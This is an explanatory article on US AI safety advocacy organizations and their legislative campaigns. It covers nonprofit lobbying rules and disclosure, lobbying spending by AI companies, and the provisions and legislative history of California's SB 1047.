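# AI safety advocacy organizations and their legislative campaigns

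## The organizations that campaign for AI safety laws

An AI safety advocacy organization is a nonprofit that tries to change law or policy to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. The field is small. A few groups have dozens of staff, several have ten or fewer, and most were founded after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These groups draft bills, lobby legislators, commission polls and hold protests, mostly in the United States, with some work in Britain and the European Union.

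These organizations want to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, known as frontier models. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so drafters use criteria a regulator can measure, such as the computing power or money used to train a model, or the developer's revenue. The organizations want to reduce catastrophic risk, which in these bills means a risk of mass casualties or very large damage from one AI-related event. Each bill sets its own threshold. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count, but a biased hiring program wouldn't, however many people it wrongs, because it harms applicants one at a time.

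On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to the leaders of the US Senate that shows roughly what the field now agrees on. The signatories called for, at a minimum, safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to pass stricter ones. Several of the groups in this section signed, as did Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, which do not focus on AI catastrophes.

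That overlap raises the question of where the field ends. Think tanks are the easiest to separate from advocacy groups, at least on paper. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) takes no institutional positions and does not lobby, while advocacy groups take positions and lobby. Technical research groups study AI systems. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), for example, does its own research, runs a computing cluster that about 20 research labs use, and has a separate sister organization for politics. Consumer, labor and civil-rights groups do lobby, but mostly about AI's current effects on people. In 2026, the progressive group Demand Progress gathered more than 130 organizations to oppose a federal bill. The Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* reports that the group's complaints were about chatbots that harm children, pornographic deepfakes,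 and automated decisions on health care and jobs.

### Origins after ChatGPT

Two open letters in 2023 brought the idea of AI catastrophe to a wide public. In March, the Future of Life Institute called on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May, CAIS published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Neither letter included draft legislation, and over the following months new organizations set out to write bills and promote them to lawmakers.

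*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), published by the news site Semafor that October, described several of these groups as they were starting out. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had begun publishing weeks earlier. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had launched in August and said it had met with two dozen lawmakers. Americans for Responsible Innovation had not yet announced itself, but a job listing revealed its plan to become "one of the major players influencing AI policy". CAIS had just registered its first federal lobbyist. Most of these groups had ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources and that had by then made AI risk one of its main causes.

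Matsakis thought that the groups belonged to one ideological tradition and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside it. That seems right about Washington in late 2023. It fits the later groups less well, because some of those that mattered most in the states came from outside that tradition.

### Groups that work in the statehouses

Encode is the clearest example of an organization that campaigns for AI safety laws. Sneha Revanur founded it as a youth organization in 2020, when she was 15. It now lists ten staff, including co-executive directors Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen in Washington and a director of California policy in Sacramento. Encode drafts and promotes bills, builds coalitions and files briefs in court. Its list of "recent wins" includes safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, a federal law against deepfake pornography, a provision on AI and nuclear launch decisions,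 and the defeat of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. This is Encode's own account, and its phrase "helped pass" can mean anything from writing the text to signing a letter. Its role in the California law, SB 53, is easier to confirm because another sponsor of the bill credited Encode by name.

The Secure AI Project works on many of the same bills. Its founder, Nick Beckstead, wrote on his personal page, *About Me* (2025), that he had recently started it after working as policy lead at CAIS. Before that, he ran the Future Fund, a grantmaker, and was a program officer at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the work on AI risk. He therefore comes from the tradition that Matsakis described. The group does not publish its donors.

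The third sponsor of SB 53, one of the best-known AI safety laws in the United States, was Economic Security California Action, which barely fits the definition of an AI safety group. Its main interest is economic power, and it campaigns for guaranteed income, tax credits for poor families and action against monopolies. The group's *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* lists seven people, starting with Teri Olle. It sponsored the bill largely because of CalCompute, a plan for public computing power that would let researchers and small firms work on AI without depending on the big companies. In the group's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), Olle gave that plan as much space as the safety rules.

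### Groups that work in Washington

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) looks the most like a conventional Washington lobby. Brad Carson, a former congressman and Under Secretary of the Army, and Eric Gastfriend, who had run a health technology company, founded it in late 2023. In *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, Carson and Gastfriend (2024) said the group would work on national security, "emerging risks", and current harms such as algorithmic bias. They also said that individuals, not industry, fund it. ARI's *Team* page lists 36 staff, many of them from congressional offices and federal agencies.

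Those earlier jobs matter because access to lawmakers is a large part of what a lobbying group offers. The filings in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* list Doug Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, a former chief economist of a Senate committee. Senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that he was writing a bill on catastrophic risk with Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). This doesn't show that ARI was involved in the bill, but its chief lobbyist would know whom to contact about it.

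The CAIS Action Fund is the political sister organization of CAIS. Its letter from the tax authorities dates from September 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks nonprofits. Varun Krovi, a former congressional chief of staff, directs the fund. Although CAIS published a one-sentence statement about extinction, the Action Fund describes its purpose as keeping US leadership in AI and guarding against national security threats. Most of the requests in its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* concern hardware: stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips, a registry of advanced chips, and chips that stop working if they turn up in the wrong country. The fund also wants protection for whistleblowers and a requirement that model providers know who their customers are.

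Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy in Washington, had to appeal publicly for money when the group's traditional donors would not keep funding it.

### Groups that want to stop or pause

The Future of Life Institute is the oldest of these organizations. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who is now its president, co-founded it in 2014, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Anthony Aguirre*, and volunteers ran it at first. By its own account, it now has more than 20 full-time staff, who work on policy, public outreach and grantmaking. In *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (June 2024), it asked the Senate for, among other things, a central federal authority for AI, rules that apply above set levels of computing power, and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if nobody can prove they were careless.

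ControlAI goes further and now calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. Its founder had argued in *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) that voluntary promises from AI companies were not enough, and proposed a global cap on the computing power used to train any AI system, along with a multinational consortium under democratic oversight. ControlAI's *About Us* page lists nine people and describes nonprofits and draft bills in both Britain and the United States, as well as a good deal of video and media work. In its best-developed campaign, the group asks British members of Parliament to sign a public statement.

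PauseAI relies on volunteers and protest. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first action was a demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *About Us* lists chapters in a dozen countries, as well as coordinated protests held in thirteen countries before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Maxime Fournes leads the global organization and Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US. Both organizations want a halt to frontier AI development until developers can prove it safe and governments have it under democratic control. PauseAI US seeks a global treaty to establish the halt and supports ordinary federal and state safeguards in the meantime.

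### From transparency to prohibition

The laws passed so far are relatively mild. California's and New York's require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks, and to report serious incidents. Laws that only require transparency don't restrict what a company can train. Illinois added a requirement for outside audits in 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require audits and also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Another House bill would require developers to keep a working method of shutting their systems down.

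The strictest proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled before the 2026 midterms. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

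The groups support different laws because they disagree about whether oversight can work at all on the systems that people fear most. ControlAI says that nobody knows how to control an AI vastly more powerful than humans. If that is true and such systems are near, a published safety plan offers little reassurance. If they are distant, or if engineers can learn to control them step by step, a ban would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit. Transparency rules would at least let outsiders see which of these situations is the real one. A group can also back a modest law as a first step towards a strict one, so it is hard to infer an organization's final aims from the bill it currently supports.

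### The opposition, and the AI companies

The organized opponents include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and trade associations such as TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce. Another opponent is Leading the Future, a network of political committees that spends on elections and whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

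Free-market think tanks supply many of the arguments against AI safety laws. When the White House was considering government testing of new models before release in 2026, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Politico that prior approval would create "a false sense of security", because no laboratory can test every situation a general-purpose technology will encounter. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute raised free-speech problems. Some supporters of safety laws agree with part of this criticism. In the same article, which Encode reproduces, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, stressed that developers have to keep monitoring and changing a model after release. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University policy researcher, added that many of the worst risks come from models that companies use internally, which a barrier to release doesn't address.

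AI companies have been on both sides of these campaigns, and sometimes one company has been on both. In 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home during dinner with a subpoena from OpenAI. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law that Encode was promoting, and in September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI's president was meanwhile funding Leading the Future. Public First, a rival election network that Carson helps to lead, has ties to Anthropic.

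### How a bill becomes law

In a US state, a legislator introduces a bill, one or more committees hold hearings and vote on it, and then the full chamber votes. The other chamber repeats the process, and the governor signs or vetoes the bill. In California, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author, and a sponsor is an outside organization that proposes the bill and campaigns for it. The sponsor may supply the first draft, find the author, testify at hearings and recruit supporters. SB 53 went through a Senate committee in April 2025, on the day Olle was in Sacramento to speak for it and another bill. That summer it passed the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills, with every Democrat in favor and the Republicans not voting. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September.

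Advocacy groups do similar work in other states without the formal title. Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same law firm to lobby in Nebraska in January 2026, days before a Republican there introduced a bill on safety plans, and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying by mid-March. *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), a Washington Examiner article whose slant is clear from its headline, reports these figures. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to a Republican legislator's campaign days before he introduced a similar bill, then commissioned a poll and texted the results to voters. Lobbyists register before they lobby, so the Nebraska timing shows little beyond advance planning. The Utah donation looks worse, but it is weak evidence that the money produced the bill, because the legislator may already have agreed with Encode. The Secure AI Project says that much of the interest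 comes from the politicians themselves.

Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft on AI. It would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, so they split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the House Science Committee had approved its share in July, but that no bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions, now the FRONTIER Act, were still waiting for a hearing in a different committee.

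Passing a bill is harder still in the Senate, where a minority can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get 60 votes. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, which he considers very hard to reach without weakening the rules. These thresholds are one reason advocates try to attach their provisions to bills Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense act, where Encode says it placed its language on nuclear weapons.

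## Legal forms, lobbying limits and disclosure rules in the United States

How much a nonprofit may spend on legislative campaigns depends on its legal form. The two main forms are the 501(c)(3), or charity, and the 501(c)(4), or social welfare nonprofit. Donors to a 501(c)(3) can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the group may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as that isn't its main activity. Its donors get no deduction, and it doesn't have to publish their names. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), which congressional staff wrote for a Senate hearing, covers the rules on both.

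Political committees exist to influence elections. An ordinary one, a PAC, can give money directly to candidates, but no individual may give it more than $5,000 a year. ARI set up one such committee, ARI PAC. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists four people who gave $5,000 each in three weeks of May and June. They were a research scientist at Adobe, a self-employed trader, and technical staff at Anthropic and at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The trader's gifts for the year had reached $10,000, so the committee noted that a refund was in process. By 3 June the committee had raised $162,500 in 2026 and given $107,000 to candidates and other committees. The recipients came from both parties and included Representative Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, and Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, who received $1,000 each.

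A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums, but it can't give to candidates or coordinate with them. Like a PAC, it must name its donors. If a donor is a 501(c)(4), however, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit and not the people who funded it. People call this dark money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes one such arrangement, a 501(c)(4) with ties to three political committees.

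### Why charities set up action funds

A charity that wants to lobby heavily can create an affiliated 501(c)(4) organization. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did this in July 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. Deductible gifts and foundation grants can pay for the charity's research and computing cluster, while the CAIS Action Fund needs donors who will give without a deduction.

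Sister organizations can share an office, employees and public representatives. Dan Hendrycks, who founded CAIS, appeared at the Action Fund's launch events in Washington in July 2024. But the charity can't subsidize the action fund. Each organization needs its own board, bank account and books, and shared employees record their hours so that each organization pays for the time they spend on its work. If a CAIS researcher spent one day a week briefing Senate staff on a chip bill for the Action Fund, the fund would owe a fifth of her salary and a fair share of the rent. A charity may make a grant to its action fund, but the grant counts against the charity's lobbying limit unless it restricts the money to charitable work.

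### How much a charity may lobby

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, a vague limit. According to the consultancy MultiState, people generally read it as less than 5%, based on court precedent. In 1976 Congress added an alternative with numerical limits, section 501(h) of the tax code. Once a charity chooses it by filing a one-page form, only spending counts toward the limit, so volunteers' time doesn't. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, churches and private foundations can't use this alternative.

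The limit depends on "exempt-purpose" spending. That covers nearly everything a charity pays for except investment management, unrelated businesses and some fundraising, as Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* explains. For a charity that spends $12 million a year, the sum goes like this:

| Exempt-purpose spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
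| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $10.5 million | 5% | $525,000 |
| **Total: $12 million** | | **$750,000** |

No more than a quarter of the total, here $187,500, may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators.

Under this formula, small groups can spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying. A charity that spends $500,000 may use 20% of it to lobby, while the $12 million charity may use 6.25%. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million, so one with a budget of $100 million can use only 1%. Congress has never adjusted the cap for inflation. A safety group that spends $2 million could put $250,000 into lobbying, enough for one or two in-house lobbyists. For a group that size, the limit alone gives little reason to set up an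 action fund.

A charity that exceeds the limit owes 25% of the excess, according to Political Law Briefing (2026), and one that overspends heavily for several years can lose its tax exemption. The grassroots limit applies separately. If the $12 million charity spent $300,000 each on direct and grassroots lobbying, it would be under its total limit but $112,500 over its grassroots limit, and would owe $28,125. A charity that exceeds both limits pays on the larger excess, under a Treasury regulation (reproduced by CustomsMobile).

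### What counts as lobbying

For a charity under 501(h), direct lobbying is a message to a legislator or an aide that refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. An unintroduced draft can count as specific legislation, so a charity that gives a senator a model bill and asks her to sponsor it is lobbying. Grassroots lobbying usually also requires a call to action, such as including the governor's or a senator's phone number in an advertisement that praises a bill.

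Much of what safety groups do falls outside these definitions of lobbying. CAIS's 2023 statement on extinction wasn't lobbying because it mentioned no legislation, even if it affected the politics of the issue. Testimony doesn't count if a committee has requested it in writing. Most meetings with federal agencies about regulations or executive orders don't count either, because regulations and executive orders aren't legislation.

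The most useful exception for research groups is "nonpartisan analysis, study or research". Despite its name, it covers reports that take a side, including those that conclude Congress should pass a particular bill. The report must set out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion, and it must not directly tell them to contact their legislators. The charity also can't distribute it only to people on one side. A charity can therefore publish a 60-page case for a bill requiring audits without using any of its lobbying limit, but even a two-line email asking supporters to call about that bill counts toward the limit.

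### What foundations may pay for

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, have less freedom to lobby than the charities they fund. A foundation that lobbies, or that earmarks a grant for lobbying, pays a penalty tax on the money. The IRS's *Treasury Decision 8308* (1990), which sets the rules for both public charities and private foundations, leaves a foundation two ways to support a charity that lobbies.

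A private foundation can support a charity that lobbies through a general support grant or a project grant. The charity can spend a general support grant on anything its own limits allow, including lobbying, as long as it has no agreement with the foundation to use the money for lobbying. A project grant can't exceed the part of the project's budget that isn't for lobbying. If a charity plans a $500,000 project on reporting AI accidents, with $400,000 for research and $100,000 for lobbying on a bill, a foundation can give up to $400,000, and the charity has to raise the rest elsewhere.

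These rules push money toward research. A foundation can fund an entire research project without considering a lobbying budget. It can't pay for an action fund's lobbying, so that money has to come mainly from individuals, who would get a tax deduction if they gave to the research instead. Even so, a $12 million charity funded entirely by general support from foundations could legally spend $750,000 a year on lobbying. If a well-funded charity does no lobbying, the reason is more likely to be caution or choice than the legal limit.

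### What lobbying reports reveal and omit

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers paid lobbying of Congress and senior executive branch officials. Lobbying firms, and organizations with in-house lobbyists, register and file quarterly reports. Firms report their income from each client and organizations report their lobbying expenses, both to the nearest $10,000. The reports also list the issues lobbied on, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists' past government jobs.

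Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 for lobbying from July to September of that year and named two lobbyists. It described most of their work as "issues related to the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". The only specific item it listed was a set of annual spending bills. The disclosure does not show which members of Congress the lobbyists met, what they asked for, or who funded them.

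Some filers disclose more. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Jeffrey Starr signed in July names about twenty bills, on subjects including chip exports, whistleblowers and AI testing, and lists "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" as an issue. The seven lobbyists it names include two former congressmen and a former aide to Nancy Pelosi, but it doesn't give a position on any of the bills. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes the same limit in company filings, which show the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took.

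A lobbying report may sometimes list bills that the filer did not lobby on that quarter. One *Lobbying Report* (2026), which Nathan Parsons-Schwarz signed in April, still lists the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023 and several other bills from the same period. Those bills died when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. Most likely, someone copied the list from one quarter to the next.

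The forms are more informative about lobbyists' careers. When ARI hired another outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, the firm's *Lobbying Registration* showed that both of its lobbyists had congressional experience. Jonathan Hale had been general counsel to Senator Maria Cantwell and had worked for two Senate committees. Narda Jones had also worked for Cantwell, as well as in the White House and as chief of staff of the Federal Communications Commission. The only issue listed on the form is "Regulation of artificial intelligence". The news service Legis1 wrongly reported that the two had no congressional experience, and took this as a sign that ARI was betting on technical expertise over connections.

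Lobbying registrations don't identify most donors. Registrants must name an outside funder only if it contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and also takes part in it or supervises it. A donor who only gives money is not listed, however large the gift, which is part of why critics complain about undisclosed donors.

California separately requires lobbyists, their firms and the organizations that employ them to register with the secretary of state and report every quarter. An organization that spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence legislation has to report even if it employs no lobbyist. The reports list the bills and the payments, but an organization doesn't have to divide its total among the bills or state its position on them. Positions are easier to find in the legislature's bill analyses, which list the sponsor and the registered supporters and opponents.

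### Three ways to count

Federal filers choose among three accounting methods. Method A uses the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act and covers only federal lobbying. Method B lets charities that chose 501(h) reuse the figures they calculate for the tax authorities, which include state and grassroots lobbying but leave out most contacts with federal agencies. Method C uses the tax definition for businesses, which also includes state and grassroots spending.

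So two similar totals can cover different kinds of spending. Defenders of Wildlife (2026), a conservation charity, reported $270,000 for April to June by method B, which could include spending on a campaign asking its supporters to write to a state legislature. ARI reported its $230,000 by method A, which excludes such spending.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the companies' own figures for July to September 2026 as $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Nvidia used a tax-code definition and the other two used method A, so Nvidia's narrow lead is very weak evidence that it spent the most on lobbying.

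Those figures add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, but they can't explain it, because a filer's choice of method doesn't change the sum of the numbers it filed. The Nvidia figures in the same article suggest that it mixes two different counts. It reports that the company spent $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026 and that its spending grew 53.5% between the second and third quarters. That would leave about $2.5 million for the first quarter, more than in the third quarter, which was supposedly a record. The higher numbers may include what outside lobbying firms reported, which would count some money twice, since a client's own total should already include the fees it pays to firms.

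### Safety groups and AI companies compared

The table compares the latest annual totals for the largest companies with the cumulative totals of two safety groups. Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories during first year* counted $71 million in federal lobbying by eight technology companies in 2025. The company figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and two sources that draw on Issue One's count: Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* and Raw Story.

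| Organization | Period | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2025 | $26.29 million | Particle.news |
| Alphabet | 2025 | $16.62 million | Raw Story |
| Microsoft | 2025 | $10.1 million | Raw Story |
| Nvidia | 2025 | $4.9 million | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $3.1 million | Axios |
| OpenAI | 2025 | nearly $3 million | *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* |
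| Americans for Responsible Innovation | April 2024 to early 2026 | $2.81 million | Legis1 |
| Center for AI Policy | 2024 to June 2025 | $531,720 | Legis1 |

Legis1 also lists $980,000 in fees to three outside firms, and it is unclear whether ARI's $2.81 million total counts them twice. Depending on the answer, ARI spent roughly $1 million to $1.6 million a year, or a third to a half of what OpenAI or Anthropic spent in 2025. That gap is smaller than the usual picture of a few nonprofits against an industry suggests. Meta spent about twenty times as much as ARI, but its reports give one total for all its lobbying, including on children's safety and privacy, so they don't show how much went to AI.

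AI companies are widening their lead over advocacy organizations in lobbying spending in 2026. Anthropic spent over $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, and then spent more than in any previous quarter. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) found that six companies, including Anthropic, paid 324 lobbyists between April and June.

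AI companies have far more money than the safety groups, but they do not spend all of it opposing regulation. Anthropic's lobbying covered AI safety standards and export controls, and the company has backed some of the same state laws as the safety groups. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the imbalance when he told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability. Treating AI companies' total spending as the opposition's budget would also overstate that budget, because the total includes Anthropic's spending.

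## California's SB 1047, passed and vetoed in 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it, and three advocacy organizations sponsored it. Both chambers passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### From an intent bill to the governor's desk

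Wiener's first attempt, in September 2023, was SB 294, an intent bill. Intent bills announce what a legislator plans to write and impose no duties. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which covered the campaign from the supporters' side and relied mostly on anonymous sources, gives two accounts of how he became interested, both of which may be true. In one, he attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco with researchers, entrepreneurs and activists. In the other, an ex-girlfriend of the blog's author explained AI risk to him, having worked out her pitch on the drive to his office.

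He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 and amended it ten times. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists the main votes:

| Date (2024) | Body | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
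| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

The official roll call in California's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) confirms the 48–16 result. Astral Codex Ten's figures for the last two votes, 49–15 and 29–9, are slightly wrong.

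Opposition grew as the bill advanced, even though Wiener was softening it. In the Assembly, seven Democrats joined nine Republicans in voting no, and two Republicans voted yes. Thirteen members who had answered that morning's roll call didn't vote on the bill, which has the same effect as voting no because a bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly.

The full Senate and Assembly hardly debated SB 1047. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists four minutes on the Senate floor in May, fifteen in the Assembly in August and two more in the Senate the next day. Most of the argument took place in committee hearings, letters and the press.

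### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which were models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on additional data, became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

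The bill listed four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, if the conduct would be a serious enough crime for a person
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

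Under the bill, developers would not have been responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a public library.

The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a copy, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

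Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer couldn't have released the model or used it internally for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. This would have prevented a company from withholding a dangerous model from the public while using it for its own research.

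Other duties would have continued after a model's release. The bill would have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Businesses that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

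The whistleblower section would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported a critical risk to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even if the company had broken no law. Developers would also have had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

The bill would have let the attorney general sue for violations. Civil penalties would have been up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model with $200 million in training compute, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. These penalties would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Injunctions had no such condition, so the attorney general could have sought one earlier.

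The bill would also have set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but only if the Legislature later provided the money.

### What changed over the summer

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the June hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), describes a bill that was tougher in most respects.

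| | June version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" that the model won't pose an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |
| State oversight | A Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with no division |
| Compliance document | Annual certification to the division | Annual signed statement to the attorney general |
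| Audits | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before release | From 2026, an annual audit |
| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| Basis for penalties | Development cost, excluding labor | Cost of computing power |
| Pricing | Developers and computing clusters must publish uniform prices | No such rule |

The best-known changes came on 15 August, when Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of prosecution for perjury if a company lied in its safety filings. He also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that concerned the developer's conduct more than its confidence in the result. A company that did everything a careful developer would do, but still couldn't be sure its model was safe, would have had a better defense under the new standard.

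The fine-tuning concession would have little effect at first. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so anyone who reached the computing threshold would also exceed the $10 million one. The $10 million threshold would matter only if computing became about three times cheaper or the state later lowered the computing threshold. Annual audits would start two years sooner, but developers would no longer need an auditor's certificate to release a model.

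Much of the pressure for these changes came from Anthropic. In a July letter, the company offered to support the bill if Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and sharply limited what the state could enforce before any harm occurred. Wiener removed the division and limited enforcement, though by less than Anthropic had asked. In August, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company wasn't certain. Astral Codex Ten describes this as coming out in support, which is a little stronger than what the company wrote.

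### The sponsors and their allies

SB 1047's official sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode), according to the committee analysis. Astral Codex Ten credits the Center for AI Safety itself rather than the Action Fund.

The sponsors contributed in different ways. The blog Astral Codex Ten guesses, plausibly, that Dan Hendrycks and his staff at the Center for AI Safety supplied the technical expertise. Economic Security California Action contributed CalCompute. According to the blog, "someone made some kind of deal" to combine that group's wish list with the safety groups' in one bill. Encode Justice brought young activists and recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

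The union itself wrote to Newsom in support, as did the National Organization for Women and the women's group Fund Her. More than 120 Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill and J. J. Abrams, signed a separate statement. Dean Ball, a policy writer who criticized the campaign, argued that these actors disliked AI in general, and that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. Astral Codex Ten partly agreed, writing that the union's letter read as though its real concern was AI that copies actors' voices and takes their jobs. The endorsements are therefore little evidence of whether the risks are real, but they showed the governor that people outside the AI safety movement would welcome the bill.

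Supporters with more technical authority included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for work on neural networks. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, also supported the bill. His support especially pleased the blog's author, because opponents had described the bill as an attempt by meddling Democrats to crush progress, and that description was hard to apply to Musk.

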